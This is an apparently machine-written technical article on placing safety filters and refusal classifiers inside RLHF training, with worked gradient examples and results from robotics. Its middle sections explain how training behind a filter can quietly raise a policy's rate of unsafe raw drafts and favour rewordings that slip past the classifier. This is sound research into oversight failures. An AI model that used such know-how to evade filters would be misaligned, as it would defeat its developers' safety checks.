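# Safety filters and refusal classifiers in RLHF training

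## How RLHF updates a model, and where a filter can sit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its responses. People compare or rate sample responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

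A safety filter is a rule or classifier that inspects a response and passes, blocks or alters it. Most filters run between a finished model and its users. A filter can also run during RLHF, in which case the scored text may differ from the text the model wrote. The raw response is the text the model sampled, and the delivered response is the filter's output.

### One training step

The model under training is the policy, written π. For a prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers with the response y. In each training step, the policy samples a response, and the reward model gives it a single score, R(x, y). The training code subtracts a baseline b, roughly the expected score for that prompt, to get the advantage. The update makes y more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says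 that a run often takes thousands or millions of batches, with policy updates between them.

The quantity to raise is the expected reward: the sum, over every possible response, of π(y | x) times R(x, y). Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible responses. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm (∇π = π ∇ log π), and this turns the gradient of the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself samples. With the baseline included, it reads:

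∇J = E[(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

J is the expected reward, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and E is the average over sampled responses. A team estimates the gradient by sampling a handful of responses, multiplying each one's log-probability gradient by its advantage, and averaging the results. This is the score-function estimator, and REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm built on it. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so log π(y | x) is a sum of token log-probabilities, and the update applies to every token of the response.

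Subtracting b does not change the average update. The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and the effects of adding a constant to every reward cancel on average. The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. If three responses score 7, 8 and 9 and there is no baseline, each sample raises the probability of its own response, and only the size of the increase separates good from bad. With b = 8, sampling the response that scored 7 lowers its probability. The argument requires b to be independent of the sampled response's own reward, a condition that *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) states explicitly for language models.

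The formula multiplies a score by the gradient of a text's log-probability. Without a filter, the score and the gradient are for the same text, but a filter can make them come from different texts. This mismatch causes most of the problems with filters in training.

### Where the baseline comes from

Training methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional model, the value function, to predict at each token the total reward the response will receive. This prediction is a learned baseline, so different tokens in one response can get different advantages. PPO also limits how far a single batch can move the policy. It computes the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and once that ratio passes a set range in the direction the advantage favours, the token's gradient drops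 to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this arrangement to the pipeline used to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still used GRPO as a baseline.

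Strictly, the group mean breaks the independence condition, since each response's reward is part of its own baseline. Lambert shows that this is harmless: the result equals the leave-one-out version, which averages only the other responses, up to a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses score alike. Take eight responses, seven with reward 1 and one with reward 0 because a filter blocked it. The blocked response gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others about +0.4 each. Had the filter blocked four of the eight, the advantages would have been −1 and +1. A rare block thus hits the individual response harder than a common one. (If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing through the reward.)

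Most RLHF runs add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before RLHF. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In practice, the code computes the sampled response's log-probability under the policy and under the reference, then subtracts a multiple of the difference from the reward, though GRPO usually puts the penalty directly in the loss. The penalty grows when the policy favours text that is improbable under the reference model. Without such restraint, a model can over-optimise the reward and start repeating itself, switching languages or producing nonsense. Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026, although many training runs for reasoning models omit it.

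### What a filter does to a response

*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) defines a filter using a classifier that assigns each response y a score t(y), where a higher score means y is more likely to be unsafe. If t(y) reaches a threshold τ, the filter outputs a rejection; otherwise y passes.

Where to put τ is partly a matter of policy. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a middle label, "controversial", which a strict setting counts as unsafe and a loose setting counts as safe. On user prompts from Aegis, a public test set, the largest version had an F1 score of 91.4 in the strict setting and 76.0 in the loose one. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 100 is perfect. On ToxicChat, another public test set, the loose setting did better, scoring 82.8 against 68.9 for the strict one. The classifier was the same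 in both settings, and the scores differed because of how well each cutoff matched the judgments of the people who had labelled the test data.

When a filter triggers, it can block the response, replace it, or edit it. A plain block delivers nothing. Chat products commonly replace the blocked text with a stock refusal, the same sentence or two whatever the model had written. An editing filter keeps part of the content. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, built one for teenage users that leaves acceptable responses alone and rewrites the others as age-appropriate guidance.

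Other filters act before the response is complete. *FreoStream* (2026) defines a stream guardrail as a classifier that judges each new token using the prompt and the text so far, then chooses "continue" or "block". It must decide without seeing how the sentence ends. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Anthropic that checks tokens in batches during generation. They train part of the system on scores averaged over a window of consecutive tokens, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole response flagged. The finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Blocks should be far more common in safety training, because teams deliberately include harmful requests.

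The last action is to forbid single tokens. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing the word game Taboo, sets the banned tokens' scores to minus infinity at every step so they can't be sampled. A second version lets the model write until it completes a forbidden word, then backs up to that word's first token, suppresses it and resumes.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that banning tokens during generation produces a different distribution of responses than rejecting whole responses that fail a filter. Suppose a model opens with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time, and the filter passes one in ten responses that open with A and all those that open with B. If failed responses are rejected and resampled until one passes, about 13% of the accepted responses open with A (0.06 out of 0.46). A token ban that permits both opening words leaves A at 60%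 and then blocks later tokens that would make the response fail.

### Unsafe is one question, refusing is another

A safety classifier estimates how likely a text is to be unsafe, while a refusal classifier detects whether a response declines the request. The two are easy to confuse because most refusals are safe, but a good answer to a harmless question is also safe, and a response that opens with an apology can still give dangerous instructions. Qwen3Guard outputs a safety label for the response and a separate line stating whether it is a refusal. An and colleagues rewrite responses classified as unsafe and also those classified as refusals, because an abrupt refusal can leave a teenager who is asking for help without support.

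A safety classifier cannot distinguish a useful safe answer from a needless refusal, so a team that relies on it alone will not detect over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. A safety or refusal classifier can also supply part of the reward without changing the text, in which case it is not acting as a filter.

### Filters in training and filters in deployment

Developers can train a model to decline requests, but many also pair it with a filter because this adds a layer of defence that they can adjust separately. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, classifiers check every request, according to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Offensive cybersecurity requests and many biology requests go to a less capable Claude model, which answers in Fable's place. The classifiers block some other requests outright, either before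 any output or midway through a response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many were harmless, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

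A filter added only at deployment does not affect the policy's training, so the model may keep writing responses that the filter discards. Robotics researchers call the physical equivalent chattering, where a controller keeps attempting a forbidden move and the filter keeps stopping it. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that training small drones with the filter on gave smoother flight and better performance under the same filter. They also warn that a controller can come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), also from robotics, treats using the same filter in training and deployment as essential, because this is how the policy learns to avoid needless overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter in training need not limit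 what the policy can eventually achieve, contrary to a long-common view in control research.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. A drone's filter slightly changes one motor command and the flight continues, so the controller gets feedback on what the corrected action led to. A chat filter typically replaces the whole response with a fixed sentence. The worry about dependence does seem to carry over, because if a filter replaced every harmful draft during training, good scores on the delivered responses are weak evidence of how the model behaves with the filter off.

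### What to do with a blocked response

Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt. Three pass the filter and earn rewards of 6, 5 and 4. The fourth is helpful and unsafe. The reward model would have given it 8, but the filter replaces it with a stock refusal, which earns 1. With the group's mean as the baseline, and leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages depend on how the team treats that fourth response:

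| Treatment of the blocked response | Reward 6 | Reward 5 | Reward 4 | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the filter, score the raw text (8) | +0.25 | −0.75 | −1.75 | +2.25 |
| Score the delivered refusal (1) | +2 | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| Give a fixed penalty (−5) | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | −7.5 |
| Drop it from the group | +1 | 0 | −1 | none |

Ignoring the filter trains the model towards the unsafe answer. Scoring the delivered text trains the model away from it in this example, but only because the reward model scores the refusal below the other answers. Every blocked draft replaced by the same refusal also gets the same reward, however bad the draft was. A fixed penalty doesn't depend on how the reward model scores refusals, but somebody has to choose its size. Drone researchers can scale the penalty to the size of the correction, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance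 between a response and the stock refusal that replaced it. Dropping the response means that its probability isn't directly raised or lowered. The choice of treatment also affects the three responses that the filter never touched. The one with reward 4 loses probability under two of the treatments, gains under one and is unchanged under the other.

The team can also relabel the response, which means treating the refusal as if the policy had written it and using the refusal's log-probability in the update instead of the raw response's. In the example, the refusal has an advantage of −3, so the update makes refusing less likely and does not penalize the unsafe draft. To teach refusals by relabelling, the team has to train the policy to imitate the filter's output as a demonstration, which is a different kind of training from the policy gradient above.

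The remaining option is to move the filter into the model, so that the policy itself declines or steers away and no separate component changes its text. The raw and delivered responses are then the same again, so the formula applies as written.

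## When the filter acts between the model and the reward

The simplest way to train with a filter is to treat it as part of the environment. The policy writes y, the filter turns it into f(y), the reward model scores f(y), and the update changes the probability of y. This is the row in the table above that scores the delivered refusal. On average, the update equals the gradient of the expected reward, but that reward depends only on the delivered text, f(y).

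### The gradient with a filter in place

With the filter on, the expected reward for a prompt x is a sum over every raw response y:

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, f(y))

The parameters under training appear only in π. Training leaves the filter and the reward model alone, so the derivative acts on π and on nothing else. The identity ∇π = π ∇ log π then gives

∇J = E[(R(x, f(y)) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

This is the unfiltered formula with R(x, f(y)) in place of R(x, y). The baseline drops out on average for the same reason as before. An average over sampled responses is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient, whatever the filter does. The derivation never differentiates f, so the filter can be a list of banned words, a classifier with a hard cutoff or a human moderator. It can even involve chance. If the filter picks at random between two stock refusals, their average reward takes the place of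 R(x, f(y)) and the argument still holds. (PPO's clipping and GRPO's division by the standard deviation bend the estimate away from the exact gradient, but they do that without a filter too.)

The argument requires that the filter f not depend on the parameters being trained. If a team saves money by using the current policy to judge whether its own drafts are safe, each update changes the filter as well as the drafts, and the true gradient has a second term that the formula omits. Replacing the filter halfway through a run is less serious. Each update is still unbiased for the filter in use at the time, but later updates optimize a different objective.

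Control researchers train in the same way. For algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues store the drone controller's original command with the reward that the corrected command earned. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark of such methods, calls this the "naive" way to record a step.

### One reward for every blocked response

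Let q be the total probability of the drafts that the filter blocks, and let r be the reward for the stock refusal that replaces them. The blocked drafts contribute q × r to the expected reward, so they contribute r∇q to the gradient. This depends on their total probability but not their content, so a draft with one bad sentence counts the same as complete instructions for a weapon. This is aliasing, a term that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduced for robot commands that a filter maps to the same safe command.

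A small model makes the effect easier to see. Suppose the policy chooses from a short list of responses, each with a logit (a raw score), and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Raising the logit of response k changes log π(y) by 1 − π(k) if y is k, and by −π(k) otherwise. Averaging over the policy's own samples gives the expected push on each logit:

push on k = π(k) × (reward for k − J)

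Two blocked drafts get the same reward, however severe each one is, so training pushes them differently only if their probabilities differ. The more probable draft gains more if the refusal earns more than the average reward J, and loses more if the refusal earns less.

A real language model has no separate logit for each response. A near miss shares most of its wording with acceptable answers, so rewarding those answers probably makes the near miss more likely too, and the flagrant draft less likely. That would be a side effect of how the network generalises, since the reward itself does not favour the near miss over the flagrant draft.

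GRPO also has a problem when the filter blocks every response in a group. The rewards are then all equal, so the reward contributes nothing to the update from that group. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) also proves this result about equal-reward groups for language-model safety training.

How often this happens depends on q and the group size G. If the responses are independent, the filter blocks the whole group with probability q^G. For groups of eight, that is 0.4% when the filter blocks half of the drafts, 43% when it blocks nine in ten, and 92% when it blocks 99 in 100. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe responses as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability of a safe response. The formula is symmetric, so a model that is safe 99% of the time produces mixed groups as rarely as one that is safe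 1% of the time. With a filter in place, the reward model can still rank the responses by helpfulness if they all pass, but not if they are all blocked, because the filter has then replaced all eight with the same text.

Varying the wording of the refusal makes this worse. Suppose the filter alternates between two stock refusals, which the reward model scores at 0.60 and 0.61. In a group of eight blocked drafts, with each refusal replacing four, the mean reward is 0.605 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO assigns advantages of +1 and −1. It then strongly reinforces half of the unsafe drafts and strongly discourages the rest, depending on which refusal the filter sent.

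One option is to remove such prompts. Before a reinforcement learning run that used safety labels as part of the reward, the Qwen Team had its model write eight responses to each harmful prompt and removed the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, that left 13,700 samples for the mode in which the model reasons before answering and 6,700 for the mode in which it does not. This filtering saves computation, but it discards the prompts on which the model is reliably unsafe.

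Another option is to change the baseline. For mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then lowers the probability of all of them. The paper proves that, on average, updates from these groups raise the chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds. A fixed baseline above r would do the same for a wholly blocked group, but it would lower the probability of near misses and flagrant drafts alike. It also can't help with a prompt on which the filter blocks practically everything the model might write. The expected reward there is r whatever the parameters are, so the true gradient is close to zero and a fixed baseline mostly adds noise.

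### Credit for a refusal the model did not write

When the filter replaces different blocked drafts with the same refusal, they receive the same reward. This aliasing removes information about which drafts are worse. The update can also have the wrong sign and reinforce unsafe text, because the reward model gave a high score to the refusal that replaced it.

Suppose a harmful prompt has three possible responses. U is an unsafe answer, which the filter blocks and replaces with a refusal. N is a refusal that the model writes itself. H is a safe partial answer, such as general information without the dangerous details. The reward model gives 0.6 to any refusal, whether it comes from the model or the filter, and 0.3 to H.

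| Raw response | Probability | Delivered text | Reward | Reward minus mean | Expected push on logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U, unsafe answer | 0.5 | Filter's refusal | 0.6 | +0.09 | +0.045 |
| N, model's own refusal | 0.2 | Model's refusal | 0.6 | +0.09 | +0.018 |
| H, safe partial answer | 0.3 | Unchanged | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.063 |

The mean reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. The filter's refusal scores 0.6, which is above the mean, but the update credits U, the unsafe answer that the model sampled. U therefore gets the largest upward push of the three. The model's own refusal has the same advantage but gets less than half the push, because the model samples it less often.

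The gap widens as training continues. If the policy follows the average gradient in small steps until H falls to 5%, U rises from 50% to about 79%, and N falls from 20% to about 16% even though its reward is above the mean throughout. Every user receives either a refusal or a safe partial answer, and the average reward rises, so a team that watched only the delivered text and the reward would think the model was becoming more cautious.

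A KL penalty slows this drift without reversing it. With a KL penalty of weight β on the raw text, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). U and N have equal rewards, so they keep their original ratio of five to two. With β = 0.1 and the starting probabilities as the reference, the optimum is about 70% U, 28% N and 2% H, so the unsafe answer is still more common than before training.

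In the earlier four-response example, the update made the blocked draft less likely because the refusal scored below the average delivered response. On harmful prompts, a reward model trained for safety should score a refusal well, so the update will probably reinforce the blocked draft instead. This error is therefore most likely on the prompts where it does the most damage.

Refusals can score well even on harmless requests. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to use tools safely, describes a case where a language model scored four attempts at a benign request. An answer based on the files in the agent's environment earned 2.5. A refusal came second with 2.0, ahead of two answers that ignored the files, even though the judge's instructions favoured helpful completion in borderline cases. If a filter had replaced an unsafe draft with that refusal, the draft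 would have received the refusal's score, the second highest in the group.

The problem is old in control research. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) studied a shield that replaces an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones, and considered giving each unsafe action the reward its replacement earned. It concluded that an optimal policy can then include unsafe actions. The paper did not count this as a failure, because the shield always replaces them, but it concluded that the shield has to stay on after training.

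### When a filter costs nothing

If the filter stays on in deployment, the delivered text is what matters. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* defines a perfect filter as one that never lets an unsafe action through and leaves every safe action unchanged. It proves that a policy trained to be optimal behind such a filter, and then deployed behind the same filter, performs as well as the best policy that never acts unsafely.

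For a single response to a prompt, a perfect filter never outputs an unsafe response and passes every safe one unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe responses. The highest reward the policy can earn through the filter is therefore the highest reward any safe response can earn. The paper extends this proof to long sequences of actions by showing that the equations for the optimal long-run reward are the same whether the policy acts through the filter or can choose only safe actions.

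The theorem does not constrain the raw policy. If a refusal is the best safe response to some prompt, a policy that always writes U is as optimal behind the filter as one that always writes N.

Its conditions are hard for a text classifier to meet, probably most of all the requirement that every safe response pass unchanged. *StepGuard* (2026) trained a language model to check an agent's tool calls before they run, and found that after supervised fine-tuning the checker was much less accurate on safe calls than on unsafe ones. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) found that heavy fine-tuning made its guard model flag harmless inputs more often. Suppose the prompt in the example also has a complete and safe answer, worth 0.9, which the filter wrongly blocks. Writing it earns 0.6, the same as writing U, so training gets no signal that it is better. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*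 (2022) warns that an inaccurate shield in control can likewise discard the best safe action.

The filter must also catch everything unsafe. A stock refusal is safe almost by construction, but an unsafe draft that the filter misses is delivered as written, and training can make such drafts more likely. If a rewording of U passes the filter and the reward model scores it 0.8, it earns more reward than any other response in the example. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that maximising reward directly yields the best policy for the environment with the modification in place, which may be one that gets around the modification.

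For that reason, a filter's accuracy before training may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained policy's outputs. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured a drop in a filter's reliability in simulated robots. Their filter predicts the effect of a command and keeps a safety margin, which they set to cover about 95% of the prediction errors in data from one policy. On policies that reinforcement learning produced later, the same margin covered as little as 3% of the errors on the drone tasks. They traced the failure to training data with too little variety in the commands, and more varied data brought median coverage on those tasks back to between 88% and 96%. A comparable case in text would be a classifier tested on one model's responses and then used after further training has changed how the model responds.

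The theorem also assumes that the filter doesn't change and that deployment uses the same one, but developers do change their filters. *LiSA* (2026), which studies safeguards for AI agents, describes retraining on new examples as the natural response when failures appear in use. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier within months of Fable 5's launch. A policy trained behind the old classifier would have been deployed behind one that blocked and missed different content.

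Some of the theorem's conditions are easier to meet with text than with robots. For example, training must start from situations in which safety is still possible. This is always true for a chatbot because it can refuse, whereas a car heading for a wall may have no safe command left.

The theorem also covers only the end point of training. It assumes that the algorithm converges, which usually requires trying enough of the available actions, and it doesn't say how fast. Even when the optimum is excellent, the policy can receive almost no gradient towards it, as with the wholly blocked groups.

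### Training behind a filter in control tasks

The experiments on filters that replace actions during training come from robotics and control, mostly in simulation. They use the same arrangement of policy, filter and reward, but each action is a command of a few numbers, and the filter usually changes those numbers as little as possible.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested its theorem on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed command and checked that the car could still reach a safe stop afterwards. It allowed no violations in five runs of each task, and the trained policies matched or exceeded the reward of policies trained without a filter. The other filter relied on a learned estimate of safety. It let some violations through, though fewer than either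 comparison method, and the final rewards still matched or exceeded theirs. An imperfect filter therefore doesn't have to ruin training, although on the circling task the policy trained behind the accurate filter earned clearly more reward than the one trained behind the learned filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. Their full method filtered the commands, penalised corrections and began each flight from a safe state. With the filter on at evaluation, the best version of this method scored 214.1, compared with 200.2 for a controller trained without the filter or any penalty, and 210.3 for the best one trained without the filter but with a penalty for violations. The scores varied by about 14 points, so the 3.8-point gap between the top two is small. The filter had a much larger effect on safety during training.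 Controllers trained without it broke a constraint on 67% to 83% of training steps, while those trained with it did so on about 0.2%. The filter made each training step about five times slower, but controllers trained with the full method needed 2.5 times fewer steps than the standard controller to pass a score of 200.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar result in the game Snake with a different kind of filter, which removes risky turns before the agent chooses. With this shield on, an agent trained with it won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without it won 54. This design doesn't have the credit problem described above because the agent chooses only from permitted moves, but the result still supports training with the filter that will be present later.

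These gains can disappear when the filter does. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew their simulated controllers with the filter switched off:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
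| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The two controllers with small penalties had learned to fly with the filter's help and could barely track the path without it. One of them was the best controller in the study with the filter on, so its filtered score did not reveal the problem. Larger penalties removed this dependence for path tracking and slightly lowered the filtered score, but every controller still broke some constraints without the filter.

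Kushwaha and Biron found that controllers can depend on a filter for safety as well as performance. They trained PPO controllers behind their filter on CartPole, a standard simulation in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. With the filter on, at most 0.2% of test episodes were unsafe. With it off, 35% were unsafe on the balancing task and 54% on a task that also required following a path. PPO controllers that had never trained with a filter were unsafe in 28% and 74% of episodes on the same tasks. The controllers trained behind the filter had therefore learned little about staying within the limits it enforced. The same happens in the three-response example. If the filter is switched off once H has fallen to 5%, the model gives users the unsafe answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% before any training.

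In the same study, aliasing stopped learning altogether in some runs. With Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the value of each command, 4 of 10 CartPole runs never learned the task, scoring between 8 and 32 while the others scored about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the possible commands to a single command. The value estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the range of commands, compared with 1.14 in a successful run, so the policy had no slope to follow. Penalizing the size of the filter's corrections restored the slope, and all four runs recovered.

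That mechanism doesn't carry over directly to RLHF. Soft Actor-Critic improves a command by following the slope of the value estimate around it, so a flat estimate stops it even when better commands exist elsewhere. The score-function estimator compares the rewards of separate samples and needs only some of them to get past the filter. PPO, which uses that estimator, reached 136 and 138 on the two CartPole tasks with the same filter and no correction penalty. A language model would stall this way only on prompts where the filter blocks nearly all of its samples. With GRPO's usual group sizes, those are prompts on which the model almost always writes something unsafe.

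## Filters that give no gradient, and filters made differentiable

The score-function estimator works with any filter, but the reward for a blocked draft doesn't indicate which change would have got it through. A gradient through the filter would, and researchers have tried several ways to build one. For language models, the evidence so far favours not differentiating through the filter. The substitute gradients are usually biased, and a model trained on a classifier's gradient can learn to change the classifier's score without changing what it writes.

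### Where the gradient stops

Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps between a parameter and the final score. If the slope of any step is zero or undefined, the parameter gets no usable gradient through that step. Two such steps lie between a language model's parameters and a filter's decision.

Sampling is one step that blocks the gradient. The network computes a probability for each token, and the sampler then picks a single token. Raising a token's probability from 0.31 to 0.32 makes the sampler pick it slightly more often, but each pick is still either that token or another. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes sampling as the only place where differentiability breaks as a model generates text. The attention mechanism, which connects each position to earlier ones, is differentiable.

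The filter's threshold, τ, also prevents a gradient. With τ at 0.5, the filter blocks a draft that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99, and slightly improving the worse draft doesn't change the verdict. The verdict's slope is zero at every score except τ, where it is undefined. The stock refusal is the same text for every blocked draft, so it adds no slope either. A method that addresses only the sampling step or only the threshold still gets no gradient from a hard filter.

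The score-function estimator avoids both steps because it differentiates only the log-probability of the sampled response. Although the filter either blocks or passes each response, the share it blocks can change gradually, so if training lowers that share from 31% to 30%, the expected reward changes only slightly.

A gradient estimated from sampled rewards becomes noisier, relative to the gradient itself, as unsafe drafts become rare. Suppose a policy with one adjustable logit writes either a draft that the filter blocks, for a reward of 0, or one that passes, for a reward of 1. If q is the probability of the blocked draft, the exact gradient for that draft's logit is −q(1 − q). With the mean reward as the baseline and q = 0.5, every sample gives exactly −0.25, so the estimate has no noise. With q = 0.01, the gradient is about −0.01, but 99 samples in 100 give −0.0001 and the remaining one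 gives −0.98. The standard deviation of a single sample's estimate is then about ten times the gradient, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient would require averaging about 9,700 samples.

Long responses add to the noise because one score multiplies the gradient of every token, relevant or not. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, notes that the variance grows with the length of the response and with the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reduces the variance with the leave-one-out baseline and cites earlier work in which this simple method performed well on language models. Training with a noisier gradient requires more samples and computing time, but the noise adds no bias.

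### Relaxing the choice of token

One way to get a gradient through sampling is to replace the chosen token with a blend of tokens. A sampler can draw a token by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the largest sum, which reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces "pick the largest" with another softmax:

ỹᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/T)

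Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is its random number and T is a temperature. The formula gives a soft token, which is a set of weights over the vocabulary that add up to 1. Nearly all the weight falls on one token when T is low, and it spreads out as T rises. The training code uses these weights to average the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them inside the model), then feeds the average to the policy as its next input and to the reward model as the text to score. Once the random numbers are fixed, every step is differentiable, so the gradient can flow from the reward back to the policy's parameters.

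The reward model then scores a blend of tokens, such as 60% "never" and 40% "always", that nobody could send to a user. The straight-through estimator instead uses the token with the highest weight in the forward pass and the soft weights in the backward pass. In the simplest version, which *Categorical Policies* (2025) sets out for robot control, the backward pass acts as if picking a token left the weights unchanged. The reward model now scores real text, but the gradient comes from a different computation from the one that produced the score. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the source of the estimator's bias.

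The bias can be severe with a confident classifier. Suppose a response consists of one word, A or B, and the reward is a safety score. For a blend with weight w on A, the score is σ(20(w − 0.5)), where σ is the logistic function. Pure B scores almost 0 and pure A almost 1, so the expected score rises at a rate of almost 1 as the probability of A rises. The simple straight-through estimator instead uses the slope of the score at the sampled word, which is about 0.0009 for either word. Nearly all of the rise happens near w = 0.5, which corresponds to no real text. The slope at both words would be zero if a hard threshold replaced the logistic curve.

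Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Nel points out that it reduces the relaxation's bias but increases its variance, and *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) warns that the signal can become uninformative as the relaxation approaches the discrete target. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the same dilemma in diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. Earlier methods for these models either fed the reward model blends of tokens, which made its scores less reliable, or fed it real tokens, which made the gradient less accurate. The paper's method mixes the two kinds of input, with a weight that adapts at each position.

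Relaxation can still work well on an easy task. Nel trained Qwen3-4B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using at most 64 new tokens and a sentiment classifier for the reward. On held-out reviews, the straight-through version averaged a reward of 0.763, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO. The standard deviation of its gradients was less than one-fourteenth of REINFORCE's. The plain relaxation averaged only 0.590, and its gradient norm sometimes exceeded 200.

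That comparison trained every method for only 250 steps at the same learning rate. REINFORCE stayed close to the reference model throughout, while the straight-through policy reached a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, so part of the gap may come from how far each policy moved. The schedule was set to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, so it was still about 1.8 when training ended. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about relaxations that come close to real sampling.

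The method also does not work with most safety filters. A soft token is a set of weights over one vocabulary, so the reward model must share the policy's vocabulary and accept blends of tokens as input. Nel suggests that PPO may still be preferable when an external reward function needs discrete text. Such reward functions include lists of banned words, human moderators and any classifier that a team can query only with finished text.

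### A learned stand-in for the filter

When a filter is a black box, a team can train a network to imitate it and differentiate the network instead. The network might predict the probability that the filter will block a draft, or the reward the draft will receive after filtering. Its output varies smoothly, so the filter's hard threshold no longer stops the gradient. Sampling discrete tokens still does, so the network also needs soft tokens or some other continuous input.

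A differentiable stand-in for a filter introduces bias because it is trained to give the right verdicts on a set of texts, while the gradient uses only the stand-in's slope. Two networks can give the same verdicts on all of those texts but differ on which small change would make a given draft safer. The policy also moves towards drafts that the stand-in rates well, including those it rates well by mistake.

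There is a way to use an imperfect stand-in without accepting its bias. Let c(y) be the reward it predicts for the raw response y, and keep the stand-in fixed during the update. Then:

∇J = E[(R(x, f(y)) − c(y)) ∇ log π(y | x)] + ∇E[c(y)]

The first term subtracts the predicted reward and the second adds its effect back, so this equation, called a control variate, holds however poor the prediction is. If c is accurate, the differences in the first term are small and so is its noise. But the second term, like the original gradient, is hard to estimate because it is the gradient of an average over discrete responses. A relaxation could estimate it if c gave sensible values for blends. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* cautions that when an objective exists only for discrete outputs, a relaxation can't serve as a faithful control variate without extra structure.

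### A filter as the policy's last layer

Control researchers can differentiate the filter itself, because their commands are numbers. Markgraf and colleagues studied filters that replace an unsafe command u with the nearest safe one:

Φ(x, u) = the command ũ that minimises ½‖ũ − u‖², subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0

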